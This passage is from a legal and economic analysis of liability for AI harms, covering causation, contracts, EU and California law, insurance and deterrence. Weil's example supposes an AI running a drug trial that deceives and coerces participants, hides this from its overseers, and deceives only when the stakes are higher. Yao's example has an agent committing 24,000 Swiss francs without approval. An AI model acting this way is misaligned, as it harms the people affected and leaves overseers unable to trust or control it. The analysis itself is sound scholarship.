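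If records are missing because of the defendant's breach, an English court can judge the claimant's evidence benevolently and the defendant's critically. Mandagere traces this principle to *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company*, in which an employer had failed to measure the noise that a worker said had damaged his hearing. The Taskforce suggests courts might do the same where a developer should have logged certain inputs, or a professional should have recorded why they trusted an output.

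English law also relaxes the "but for" test in some cases with several wrongdoers. Suppose software, a hospital's own radiologist and an outside reader each check a scan, and the hospital investigates only if at least two of them flag it. All three miss a tumor, each because someone was careless. Each defendant can say its own mistake made no difference, because one flag would not have been enough. Under the principle of *material contribution*, a court may still hold a defendant liable if its breach contributed materially to the harm. Mishcon de Reya notes that courts already apply this principle in industrial disease and clinical negligence cases, and that the Supreme Court has recently endorsed it more generally.

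A separate exception comes from *Fairchild v Glenhaven*, in which workers had developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. Scientists could not determine which employer's asbestos was responsible. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) explains that the House of Lords accepted proof that an employer's breach had materially increased the risk. A patient who cannot show which of two faulty systems changed her drug dose might rely on similar reasoning. Courts have not applied the exception outside personal injury, so an investor who lost money could not count on it.

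The Taskforce concludes that the difficulties of proving causation with AI are "neither more severe nor different in kind" than those in other fields.

### What it costs to prove

Lawyers who represent injured people are less confident. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers' *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), a response to the draft Statement, considers a refrigerator that overheats and burns down a house after a software update. The Taskforce thought the owner need only show that the refrigerator was defective, whether the software or a faulty part caused the fire. The association replies that a manufacturer with money and experts will blame the company that made the AI chip. That company is probably abroad, and the importer may have no insurance. The owner doesn't have the software, so can't look for the fault.

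The association also worries that a court might treat a system's newly learned behavior as an intervening act, which would break the chain of causation between the developer's choices and the harm and leave nobody liable. The Taskforce's final Statement partly answers this concern by comparing an autonomous AI to a child, whose actions usually do not break the chain.

The association's members would benefit from easier claims, but they also know which cases law firms turn down. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, which advises companies on reducing their exposure, identifies the same problems. Developers, data providers, hospitals and clinicians may all contribute to one decision, and it may be impossible to tell whether the tool, the clinician or both caused an error.

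The Taskforce describes what a court could do with a claim that reaches trial, whereas the association describes why a claim may never be brought. Suppose an American patient has lost $150,000. Her lawyer will receive a third of the damages if she wins and must absorb the expert fees if she loses. Suing only the radiologist costs $30,000 in expert fees and has a 50 percent chance of success. Adding the developer raises the chance to 60 percent but raises the fees to $90,000.

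- **Radiologist only:** 0.5 × $50,000 − 0.5 × $30,000 = a gain of $10,000
- **Radiologist and developer:** 0.6 × $50,000 − 0.4 × $90,000 = a loss of $6,000

These figures leave out the lawyer's time, which would make the second option even worse. A sensible lawyer would therefore sue only the radiologist, even though suing the developer too would make the patient more likely to win. Opaque software may move liability toward professionals without preventing claims altogether. Patients with small losses, and those whose doctors behaved reasonably, are the most likely to get nothing.

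### *Sampson v. HeartWise*

Joshua Sampson was 29 when he went to a clinic in Albertville, Alabama, for heart screening in August 2015. His father had died of a congenital heart defect, and the family wanted to know who had inherited it. The clinic licensed its screening program from HeartWise. Clinic staff performed up to 31 tests on each patient and sent the data to HeartWise, whose software marked each result as normal or abnormal. Sampson's report listed his heart ultrasound measurements as normal. His mother testified that a nurse practitioner told him he was healthy. He died 17 days later of a different congenital heart condition.

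His widow sued the clinic, its two doctors and HeartWise. In 2023 the Alabama Supreme Court upheld a judgment for HeartWise on negligence. Hogan Lovells attributes this result to the license, under which the clinic "retains final decision-making authority with respect to patient care". The full opinion, *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* on FindLaw, shows that the license was only part of the reason.

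The widow had accused HeartWise of misreading the tests and failing to diagnose her husband, but reading the tests and making the diagnosis were the doctors' responsibilities. The court accepted that HeartWise was responsible for entering data correctly and for the accuracy of the software's protocols, but the widow had neither alleged nor proved a mistake in either. Her own cardiologist testified that the program was built for people in their fifties. He blamed the clinic for using it on a 29-year-old and said he was not criticizing HeartWise.

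A license can therefore protect a vendor by establishing which tasks belong to the doctor, but *Sampson* gives it little protection if its software is wrong. The patient with the missed tumor should allege a specific software fault and find an expert who will testify to it. Her case may still be harder than the widow's, because HeartWise's software applied protocols that a doctor had designed and an expert could have examined.

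The court also revived the widow's fraud claim against HeartWise. She alleges that its website promised a program that would detect serious health risks, and the court found enough evidence that her husband had relied on the site. A vendor therefore takes a risk if it tells clinics that its product only assists doctors but tells patients that it will find their disease. The negligence claims against the clinic and doctors survived because those defendants had never asked the trial judge to dismiss them. The court did not decide whether anyone had been negligent.

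### How contracts divide the loss

A contract between a hospital and a vendor cannot take away the patient's claim, because she never agreed to the contract. But it can determine who finally bears the loss. Vendors commonly cap their liability, often at one year's fees. A contract may also contain an indemnity, a promise to cover the other side's losses from certain claims.

Suppose a court awards the patient $800,000 and finds the hospital and vendor equally responsible. The hospital pays $60,000 a year for the software. If the court enforces the contract as written, the loss falls as follows:

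| Term in the contract | Hospital bears | Vendor bears |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing on the subject | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Vendor's liability to the hospital capped at one year's fees | $740,000 | $60,000 |
| Hospital indemnifies vendor against patients' claims | $800,000 | $0 |
| Vendor indemnifies hospital against claims involving software errors | $0 | $800,000 |

The second row assumes that the patient collects everything from the hospital. *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) notes that in England she can, and that the hospital can then claim a contribution from the developer under a 1978 statute. Many American states instead make each defendant pay only its own share, so the patient may lose $400,000 if the vendor is bankrupt.

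A&O Shearman describes vendors as a "squeezed middle". A vendor may promise a hospital generous cover but be unable to get the same promise from the developer of the underlying model. If the model fails, the vendor pays the difference. Small clinics are often in an even weaker position because they have to accept the vendor's standard terms. Finance has similar contracts. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses that an AI agent causes.

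The injured person's own fault can also reduce what she receives. If the patient ignored a letter asking her to return for another scan, an English judge might cut her damages by a quarter, to $600,000. This defense, called contributory negligence, can never defeat a claim entirely in England, though it still can in Alabama and a few other American states. The Taskforce thinks contributory negligence is more likely to matter when the claimant is a business, for example one that ignored a vendor's warnings or did not step in when errors first appeared.

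### Suing the developer for negligence

The patient's chances against a developer depend partly on how specialized its product is. The Taskforce thinks that the developer of a scan-reading tool may owe patients a duty of care if it knew or should have known that errors were likely, would be hard for radiologists to detect, and would cause harm. It compares this to *Hollis v Dow Corning*, a Canadian case in which a manufacturer had not adequately warned surgeons that its breast implants could rupture. A developer that has issued updates to fix safety risks may be more likely to owe a duty, because it has taken on some responsibility for keeping the product safe.

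The developer of a general-purpose model has a better defense. People can use such a model for almost anything, so a claimant may be unable to show that the developer should have foreseen the use that harmed her. English courts are also reluctant to recognize a duty to an unlimited class of people.

This defense is narrow because it covers only unforeseeable kinds of harm. Anyone could predict that a model used to read scans will miss some tumors, even if nobody could predict that it would miss this patient's. Pinsent Masons quotes the Taskforce's view that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for what an AI does autonomously, unless "acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". A developer that advertises its model's skill with medical images can hardly claim that medical use was unforeseeable. The defense should succeed, however, if a hospital reads scans with a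 model that the developer sold for writing code.

### Product liability in America and Europe

In a product liability claim, the patient has to prove that the product was defective, but usually not that anyone was careless. Hogan Lovells reports that US courts have been reluctant to treat standalone software as a product, especially if it only gives information or advice. That may be changing, since in 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character Technologies over the design of its chatbot app. In England, strict liability generally covers AI only when it is part of a physical product.

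The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) expressly treats software as a product. Under a correction published in May 2026, it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. Older products stay under the previous directive. The new one would help the patient with the missed tumor in several ways:

- **Evidence.** Once she has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
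- **Complexity.** If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The court then presumes it, and the company may try to prove otherwise.
- **Several contributors.** If a defective product and the radiologist's mistake both contributed, the company still owes her the full amount.
- **The underlying model.** The maker of a defective component can be liable too, which could include the developer of a general-purpose model.
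- **Contracts.** No contract can limit the company's liability to her.

The patient must ordinarily still prove a defect, and a missed tumor may not be one. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and nobody is entitled to expect software that finds every tumor. She could answer that when a product's "very purpose is to prevent damage," courts must consider any failure to fulfill that purpose. No court has yet decided how this applies to a diagnostic tool that performs as well as its developer promised. A company can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defense for some products.

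The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It does not cover purely financial loss, so it would not help a client whose robo-adviser chose bad investments. It also depends on national legislation. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament by December 4. An injured Austrian generally could not rely on the directive alone against a private company.

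A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made negligence claims easier to prove, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) covers renewed calls for such rules, and *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament are divided.

California has made a narrower change. Since January 2026, AB 316 has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They may still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it, or that someone else was at fault.

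| | England | EU directive | California with AB 316 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the patient prove carelessness? | Yes, for standalone software | No, but she must prove a defect | Yes in negligence; no in product liability, if the court treats the software as a product |
| Special help with proof | Courts may infer facts from missing records | Disclosure orders and presumptions | None from AB 316 |
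| Can a company blame the AI's autonomy? | Only if acts of that kind were unforeseeable | Not as a defense in itself | No, but it can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable |

AB 316 may therefore help less than it seems to. A vendor could no longer tell a jury that the software acted on its own, but it could use much of the same evidence to argue that nobody could have foreseen the error.

### A proposal for AI agents

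An AI agent makes responsibility harder to divide because it chooses many of its own steps. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, suggests that courts classify the step that caused the harm by how the person and the AI were working together then.

If the person controlled each step, the AI was a tool and ordinary product law applies. If the person set a goal and the agent chose how to reach it, the agent resembles an independent contractor, whose client is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. The developer or deployer may then have to pay for high-risk steps that the user never approved. A professional who followed the AI's advice should have questioned it, but the developer may be liable if the system's output concealed how uncertain the advice was. If an agent drifts into pursuing a goal that nobody gave it, Yao would hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design.

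In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He had set the goal but had not approved the sponsorship. Yao would ask whether the system had a spending limit or required confirmation before a large commitment.

A court would decide between these categories by reading the agent's log of instructions, actions and approvals. If the log were missing or selective, the court could draw an adverse inference against whoever controlled the logging. This inference is the easiest part of the proposal to adopt, because courts already treat missing evidence in a similar way. It would also give companies a reason to keep logs even when those logs might hurt them.

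The categories are less certain. Suppose a hospital tells an agent to shorten its waiting list, and the agent cancels a patient's follow-up scan. The hospital would say that the agent drifted, and the developer would say that canceling appointments is an obvious way to shorten a list. Yao's test supports the developer's description, since the log would connect the cancellation to the hospital's goal. The developer could still be liable for letting the agent cancel medical appointments without confirmation. In either case, the patient may find it simplest to sue the hospital if it has a non-delegable duty.

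### What insurance pays

Most individual doctors could not pay $800,000, so whether the patient is compensated may depend on insurance. Malpractice insurance covers negligent professional services, usually without specifying the doctor's tools, so it should cover a radiologist who relied carelessly on AI. A business's general liability insurance covers injuries to other people but often excludes professional services. A software vendor usually buys errors and omissions insurance, which covers customers' financial losses, such as a hospital's lost revenue, but often excludes bodily injury, such as a patient's cancer.

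In January 2026, new exclusions for generative AI became available for American general liability policies. Verisk, whose standard wording many insurers use, drafted them, and each insurer can choose whether to add them. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) arising out of generative AI. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a wider exclusion that applies to any use of AI, for some professional and management policies.

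An exclusion limited to generative AI could produce odd results. It might not apply to a claim about software that only marks suspicious areas on a scan, but it could apply to a claim about an AI scribe that left a symptom out of a patient's notes. American courts often read "arising out of" broadly, so an insurer might refuse to pay even if a person's mistake also contributed to the harm.

An insurance exclusion does not cancel the defendant's liability, but it may leave nobody able to pay in full. Suppose a small clinic owes a patient $800,000 and has $150,000 in assets. She receives the full amount if the clinic's insurance covers the claim, but may receive $150,000 or less if an AI exclusion applies. A large hospital could pay from its own funds. In England, a state-backed scheme covers clinical negligence claims against NHS Trusts, so private insurers' exclusions matter less to the Trusts'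 patients.

These exclusions also affect how a patient should present her case, because the more convincingly she proves that the AI caused her injury, the more easily an insurer with an exclusion can refuse to pay. Her lawyer should therefore get copies of the defendants' policies before deciding what to allege. If the clinic's policy excludes AI, the lawyer may do better to argue that the radiologist misread a visible tumor and to say as little as possible about the software.

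## Whether the threat of liability changes behaviour

Besides compensating the injured patient, damages could protect many others if the prospect of paying them makes hospitals and developers careful beforehand. Economists expect a firm to take a precaution when it costs less than the liability it would avoid. The threat of liability therefore works only if victims sue, courts find fault and the firm can pay.

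### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose an AI system's advice causes a $500,000 loss in 2 of every 1,000 uses. A human check costs $300 per use and lowers the rate to 0.5 in 1,000.

| Expected cost per use | Without the check | With the check | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to everyone affected | $1,000 | $250 | $750 |
| Liability, if the firm pays every valid claim | $1,000 | $250 | $750 |
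| Liability, if it pays one valid claim in five | $200 | $50 | $150 |

Society gains $750 from a check that costs $300. A firm that pays every valid claim would make the check for its own sake. A firm that pays one in five saves only $150, so it doesn't check. It would start only if it expected to pay more than two valid claims in five. (The table treats every loss as a valid claim. Under negligence law, a firm that checked might owe nothing for the remaining losses. Its saving would then be $200, which is still too little.)

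A court could correct this by multiplying damages. If one victim in five collects, an award of five times the loss, or $2.5 million, brings the firm's saving back to $750. Any multiplier above two would be enough to make this firm run the check, but if the check cost $700, the multiplier would have to be nearly five. The right multiplier is hard to set because it depends on how many victims never collect, and courts do not see those victims.

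Steven Shavell, who studies the economics of law at Harvard, set out the general choice between liability and safety regulation four decades ago. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, named four considerations:

| Consideration | Favors liability | Favors regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | Firms know more than officials | Officials know more than firms |
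| Ability to pay | The firm can cover the harm | The harm could exceed the firm's assets |
| Chance of a lawsuit | Victims know who harmed them and will sue | Harm is hard to trace or spread thinly |
| Administrative cost | Accidents are rare, so courts seldom have to act | Courts would have to hear many costly cases |

These considerations conflict for AI. A developer usually knows its model better than any official does, which favors liability. But a person refused a loan or sent home from hospital may never learn that a model was involved, which favors regulation. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Shavell showed that using both is generally better, because regulators make mistakes when they lack information, and liability is too weak when some firms escape lawsuits or cannot pay.

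### Firms that cannot pay

Suppose a company with $1 billion in assets runs a system that has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm. A precaution that halved the chance would save society $50 million a year but save the company only $5 million, because the company cannot lose more than it has. A precaution that instead halved the size of the disaster would also save society $50 million a year, but it would save the company nothing, since the company would go bankrupt either way. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* likewise argues that additional harm costs a frontier AI developer nothing once it is bankrupt.

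Economists call a company *judgment-proof* if it could not pay the damages it might owe, which weakens its incentive to take care. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reports strong evidence of this effect in environmental law, including a study of drilling companies in which compulsory insurance improved the results. He adds that a company near bankruptcy may spend more freely on safety, because the money would otherwise go to its victims. This matters less for rare disasters, because the disaster probably won't happen and the company will keep whatever it saves on safety.

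Trout says that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company, because each has net assets in the hundreds of billions. He is much less sure that AI start-ups could, because their assets are mostly software and staff who can leave. His figures for the start-ups date from 2025 and the largest were growing fast, so he may already be wrong about them. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in concluding that insurance can help.

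Small companies can be judgment-proof against much smaller losses. Amir, Chriki and Omer (2026), in *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services*, point out that a start-up can sell automated legal help to thousands of people at little cost, so one systematic error could create losses far beyond the company's assets. They add that many such companies disclaim liability by calling their product "legal information". They also note that customers are badly placed to sue, since those who use the software because they cannot afford a lawyer would need one to challenge it.

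### How few injured patients claim

Medicine offers the best evidence on this question, because researchers can compare hospital records with lawsuits. In the Harvard Medical Practice Study, doctors reviewed the records of patients hospitalized in New York in 1984. *Relation between malpractice claims and adverse events due to negligence* (Localio, Lawthers and Brennan, 1991) matched those records with malpractice claims across the state. Of 280 patients injured by negligence, eight had filed a claim. After weighting the sample to represent the whole state, the researchers estimated that 1.5 percent of patients injured by negligence filed claims, with a confidence interval of zero to 3.2 percent.

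In the same study, New York had an estimated 27,179 negligent injuries and 3,570 malpractice claims, or 7.6 injuries per claim. The share of victims who sued was lower than the roughly 13 percent this ratio implies, because most of the claims in the sample came from patients whose injuries the reviewers did not attribute to negligence.

*Negligent care and malpractice claiming behavior in Utah and Colorado* (2000) found the same pattern in 14,700 records from 1992. Among patients injured by negligence, 97 percent did not sue. Fourteen of the 18 patients who filed claims had no discernible negligence in their records. Patients who were poor, over 75 or only slightly disabled by the injury were especially unlikely to claim.

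In the example above, at a claim rate of 3 percent, a $300 check would save the firm only $22.50, even if it paid every claim. That overstates the problem for a $500,000 loss, since badly injured people sue more often. But many claims fail. Studdert and Hall, quoted in gutsandgrowth's *Fewer Malpractice Cases Per National Practioner Data Bank* (2022), write that about a third of claims end in a settlement with payment and that patients lose about 80 percent of trials. The number of paid claims against American physicians had fallen by 75 percent in twenty years.

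The malpractice system distinguishes only weakly between good and bad care. According to *Medical malpractice as an epidemiological problem*, a negligently injured patient is on average more than 20 times as likely to claim as another patient. But most claims involve no negligent injury, because few patients are negligently injured. Suppose a hospital treats 10,000 patients and injures 100 through negligence. If 2 percent of those 100 claim, and 0.1 percent of the rest do, the hospital faces two valid claims and about ten others. If it halved its negligent injuries, its total claims would fall from about twelve to eleven, a drop it could easily mistake for luck.

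### Whether malpractice liability improves care

If the threat of liability makes doctors more careful, care should be better where that threat is greater. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020), published in the medical journal *JAMA*, reviewed 37 studies of this question. Some studies measured several outcomes, so the rows below add up to more than 37.

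| Outcome | Studies | No association with liability | Limited or partial evidence of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Births | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Deaths, outside obstetrics | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Readmissions and avoidable admissions | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures, such as safety and patient satisfaction | 12 | 7 | 5 |

The review of 37 studies found that greater liability, at least in its current form, was not associated with better care. Sage and Underhill (2020) accepted this conclusion in an accompanying editorial, *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care*, but explained why the studies might miss an effect. In 21 of them, researchers measured liability by claims or insurance costs, and careless doctors attract more of both. If liability improves care while bad care produces claims, the two effects can cancel out in the results. Many doctors also don't know the law in their own state, so a reform may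 not change what they do.

Changes in the law give a cleaner test. Between 2003 and 2005, Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas capped damages for pain and other losses that have no market price. *The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) found higher rates of preventable harm in hospitals after such caps took effect. This is the best direct evidence that malpractice liability prevents some injuries.

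The newest review, *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026), is less favorable to liability. It assessed more than 100 findings and concluded that these caps reduced many kinds of treatment without generally making patients worse off. A hospital association funded the review, and hospitals benefit from caps, but it does report contrary results, including a study that found more deaths from medical and surgical complications after caps. Courtemanche and Garuccio also warn that a finding of no effect may only mean that the data were too imprecise to show one.

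Both reviews mostly compare more liability with less, and contain little about the effect of having none. The nearest test comes from American military bases, where doctors are immune from malpractice suits over active-duty patients. Courtemanche and Garuccio describe two studies by Frakes and Gruber, who found less testing and lower inpatient spending under immunity, and no detectable change in outcomes for mothers and babies. The finding on outcomes is hard to reconcile with the idea that liability strongly deters poor care, although military doctors still answer to their superiors.

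The finding that may matter most for AI comes from *Does medical malpractice law improve health care quality?* (Frakes and Jena, 2016). Care showed signs of improving when states began to hold doctors to a higher clinical standard, and it did not measurably worsen when states capped damages. If that is right, telling professionals clearly what the law expects does more to change their behaviour than increasing the damages they might owe.

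Evidence from outside medicine is no clearer. Nearly a dozen attempts to measure whether liability makes drivers more careful have produced mixed results, according to Jotwell, a site where law professors review new scholarship.

### What carries over to AI

The low rate of claims in medicine probably carries over to AI. A patient knows that she was in hospital, but a customer whose model gave her slightly worse advice than her neighbor's has no bad event to investigate. Regulators can make up for some of the missing claims, as the SEC did when it penalized Two Sigma without a client having to sue.

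The weak effect on doctors may carry over less well to software companies, which make decisions about safety differently. A doctor has to take care with every patient, and already has strong reasons to do so, such as conscience, reputation and pride in the work. A developer can fix a fault once for all its users. A $20 million repair that covers a million uses costs $20 a use. Even a firm that pays only one valid claim in five would make that repair if it saved $150 a use in claims. Sage and Underhill similarly expect liability to work better on hospitals than on individual physicians, because most serious errors have organizational causes. Weak liability could therefore be enough to improve a model, provided it falls on the company that can change the model.

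Professionals who use AI case by case look more like the doctors. Lawyers kept filing hallucinated citations long after courts began fining people for them, though checking a citation takes minutes. If clear standards change behaviour more than large awards do, liability is unlikely to change much about how professionals use AI for now, because few professions have settled what careful use requires.

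### How pressure could reach a developer

Most duties fall on the deployer, so they affect the developer mainly through its customers. Purchasing can't give the developer a larger incentive than the deployer has. Suppose a developer could build a model that cut the error rate as much as the human check does. That model would be worth $750 a use to society but only $150 to a hospital that pays one valid claim in five. If it costs an extra $200 a use, the hospital will not buy it and the developer has no reason to build it.

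A hospital can still use what bargaining power it has to ask for error rates on patients like its own, demand notice of updates, insist on an indemnity for software faults, and refuse to renew if performance falls. Stanford HAI's *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (2024), which draws on 51 court decisions about injuries involving software, calls carefully negotiated licenses an important way for health organizations to reduce their risk. Those decisions suggest that contracts matter so much because injured people struggled to sue developers directly. Courts are reluctant to treat software as a product, federal law blocks state injury claims over some devices that the Food and Drug Administration has cleared, and most states require proof that a safer design was available.

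Developers may also be able to satisfy the law by warning the professional instead of changing the model. Yao compares AI with prescription drugs, where an adequate warning to the doctor can discharge the manufacturer's duty to warn the patient. By analogy, a developer that told radiologists how uncertain its system was would leave them responsible for checking it. Such a warning is useful if it is specific, but putting the same caution on every answer shifts liability to the professional without making anyone safer.

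Insurers can apply pressure that a single customer cannot. An insurer that pays for a hospital's AI errors has a reason to find out which systems cause the errors and to charge more to cover them. Yao suggests lower premiums for AI agents that keep reliable logs and ask before taking risky steps. Trout cites the precedent of American auto insurers, which together funded an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well vehicles protect people in a crash. Those ratings influence car buyers, which puts pressure on manufacturers, and ratings of AI models could put similar pressure on developers.

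But insurance also weakens the incentive it passes on, because an insured firm loses less by being careless. Economists call this *moral hazard*. Insurers limit it with deductibles, inspections and premiums based on each customer's record, but these all need loss data, which barely exist for new systems. Trout also cites critics who found insurers underpricing risk to win business, or helping customers avoid liability by complying only on paper and hiding information. Some insurers can now exclude AI from their policies, and those that do have no reason to inspect it.

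This pressure on suppliers is absent in several common situations. A person who consults a general chatbot has no hospital or law firm to bargain for her. A small clinic can't negotiate with its supplier, and a firm that downloads a free model has no supplier to negotiate with. The pressure also doesn't help people to whom the deployer owes no duty.

### Weil's proposal for harm too large to insure

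In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which compensation would be impossible. To make developers take account of disasters that would bankrupt them, he proposes that courts use tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence) to make them pay for the risk earlier, when a system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse.

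His example, in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), is an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them, and hides this from the humans in charge. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion:

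0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

Each participant would therefore receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000. A developer that expected such awards would have reason to look for signs of deception before deployment.

Current law is an obstacle to Weil's proposal. American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which claimants could seldom prove against a developer. Weil replies that state courts or legislatures could drop the malice requirement, and that the purpose of punitive damages supports doing so. He would prefer legislation, since developers would then know the rule before the first case. Courts also distrust awards that are a high multiple of the actual loss, and Weil's award is 200 times the loss. This obstacle is harder to remove, because the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards far above a single-digit ratio would satisfy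 the Constitution.

The jury would also have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. If it chose 0.02 percent instead of 0.2 percent, the award would fall from $2 billion to $200 million, and expert witnesses could disagree by far more than a factor of ten. Weil answers that a regulator deciding how strict to be must make the same estimate, at least implicitly, before anyone has seen the system fail. He is right that the difficulty is general, but a jury awarding damages has to name a figure, while a regulator can require a test for deception without putting a price on the catastrophe.

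A deeper problem is that the proposal depends on dangerous systems causing smaller harms first. If only one in ten does, the developer's expected payment falls from $2 billion to $200 million. Restoring the full incentive would take a $20 billion award, which many companies could not pay, so the judgment-proof problem returns. Weil concedes that his approach works badly if such warnings are unlikely. In comments on *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, he also accepts that a company might learn to prevent the smaller harms without much reducing the large risk. In his example, a company might train a system to stop deceiving people in drug trials, but the system would still deceive people when the stakes were higher. To address this, he would make punitive damages depend on how closely the two risks move together, which would make the jury's task even harder.

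Weil was responding to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who think tort law should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives. They doubt that tort law can handle very large harms and worry that strict liability would slow innovation. Weil's best reply is that officials cannot write rules that would ensure highly capable AI is reliably safe, because nobody yet knows how to make it so. Negligence law has the same weakness, because it requires only established precautions. Strict liability would give developers a reason to discover new ones, because they would have to pay for harm regardless of fault.

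Even so, Weil leaves several problems to other policies. He doubts that liability can restrain a developer abroad or one that a government has taken over. It also cannot reach a company whose published research pushes its rivals to hurry. He would also require insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, so that a developer could not deploy a model unless it persuaded an insurer or investors to back it. That requirement is close to licensing, as he partly admits. It may affect developers more than the punitive damages would, since it applies before anything has gone wrong.

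### When liability discourages the wrong thing

Fear of liability can also make people too cautious. Suppose a diagnostic tool prevents three $500,000 injuries in every 1,000 uses and causes one. Patients gain a net $1,000 per use. But if one valid claim in five succeeds, the hospital can expect to pay about $100 per use for the injuries the tool causes. It gains nothing from the injuries the tool prevents unless patients could have sued over those too, and they usually can't while most hospitals work without the tool. A hospital that considered only liability would therefore not use it.

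Stanford HAI warns that exaggerated fears can have this effect, and notes that older software for guiding clinical decisions prevented injuries and malpractice claims. Brian Daly of the SEC addressed the same concern in finance, reassuring fund companies about liability when he urged them to try AI agents.

In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld (2026) argues that strict liability could hurt the people it is meant to protect by greatly raising the cost of insuring against injury. His view carries weight because he leads the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI. Weil would reply that a company should bear the risks it creates, and that governments can subsidize AI's wider benefits directly. That reply is persuasive for a frontier developer with large profits, but less so for a cheap service whose users have no alternative.

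Amir and colleagues imagine a man named Joe whose airline cancels his $50 flight and resists a refund. A lawyer would charge $500, so he would give up. A $10 AI tool makes the claim worth pursuing. If the law required a lawyer to review each letter, and the review took 15 minutes at $200 an hour, the price would rise to $60 and Joe would give up again. The case for skipping the review weakens if a bad letter could cost him more than the $50 he hopes to recover. Amir and colleagues mention that courts have penalized people representing themselves for AI-generated errors, a risk Joe may not know about.

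Liability can also reward checks that only look like oversight. The firm in the earlier example pays one valid claim in five and expects to pay $200 a use. A real check would cost it $300 and save it $150. If it instead paid someone $5 a use to glance at each answer and click "approve", and the resulting record halved its chance of losing in court, it would save $100 without preventing any harm.

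| | Cost to the firm | Liability avoided | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real check | $300 | $150 | $750 |
| Click to approve | $5 | $100 | $0 |

This can happen without anyone intending it. Yao warns that people may get used to confirmation prompts, so those who checked properly at first can end up clicking without checking. Doctors' defensive tests are a similar response, since they protect the doctor more reliably than they help the patient.

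A court or insurer can make sham human review less attractive by asking how well a check works and giving no credit simply because a person was involved. A firm could test its reviewers by planting 50 known errors in a month's output, before anything reaches a client, and counting how many they catch. If they catch 45, the approval record is good evidence of care, but if they catch four, it is evidence that they were approving work without properly checking it.

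## Which gaps need new rules

A court can find that a check was a sham only if somebody brings a case. Harm can therefore go uncompensated even when the law already imposes a duty. One way to tell whether a new duty is needed is to imagine a victim with unlimited money and perfect evidence suing a defendant who can pay. If she would lose, no duty exists and she needs a new one. If she would win, the duty exists, but real victims may not know about the harm, may be unable to afford a lawsuit, or may win and never collect. They need money, data or better remedies. If good lawyers disagree about whether she would win, the law is unsettled, and guidance or a ruling may be enough.

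A legislature that mistakes weak enforcement for a missing duty may only add a second duty that nobody enforces. The table applies the test to six supposed gaps, with small and large losses on separate rows.

| Supposed gap | Result of the test | Possible rule | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice with no licensed person behind it | Professional duty probably missing | Registration; ban on posing as a professional | Less cheap help for people who can't afford a professional |
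| Harm to people who are nobody's client | Duty missing for many financial losses | Notice and review of automated decisions | Paperwork |
| Losses too small to sue over | Duty exists but few victims enforce it | Fixed damages; refunds through regulators | Awards far above the harm |
| Losses too large to pay | Duty exists but victims can't collect | Compulsory insurance | Premiums that small firms can't afford |
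| Risks only the developer can see | Duty to reveal them mostly missing | Incident reports; audits | Staff time; too few auditors |
| AI agents that act before anyone reviews them | Partly unsettled, partly missing | Confirmation of large steps; a rule on who pays | Slower agents |
| Generative AI in banks | Duty exists but its content is unsettled | Guidance; a safe harbor | A standard that goes out of date |

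### The case for waiting

People who favor relying on existing law, as the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce mostly does, value its flexibility. A judge can apply "reasonable care" to a product that didn't exist when the last case was decided, while a statute describes the technology its drafters knew. A new rule can also be too broad, as with the SEC's withdrawn proposal on predictive tools, whose definition seemed to cover spreadsheets.

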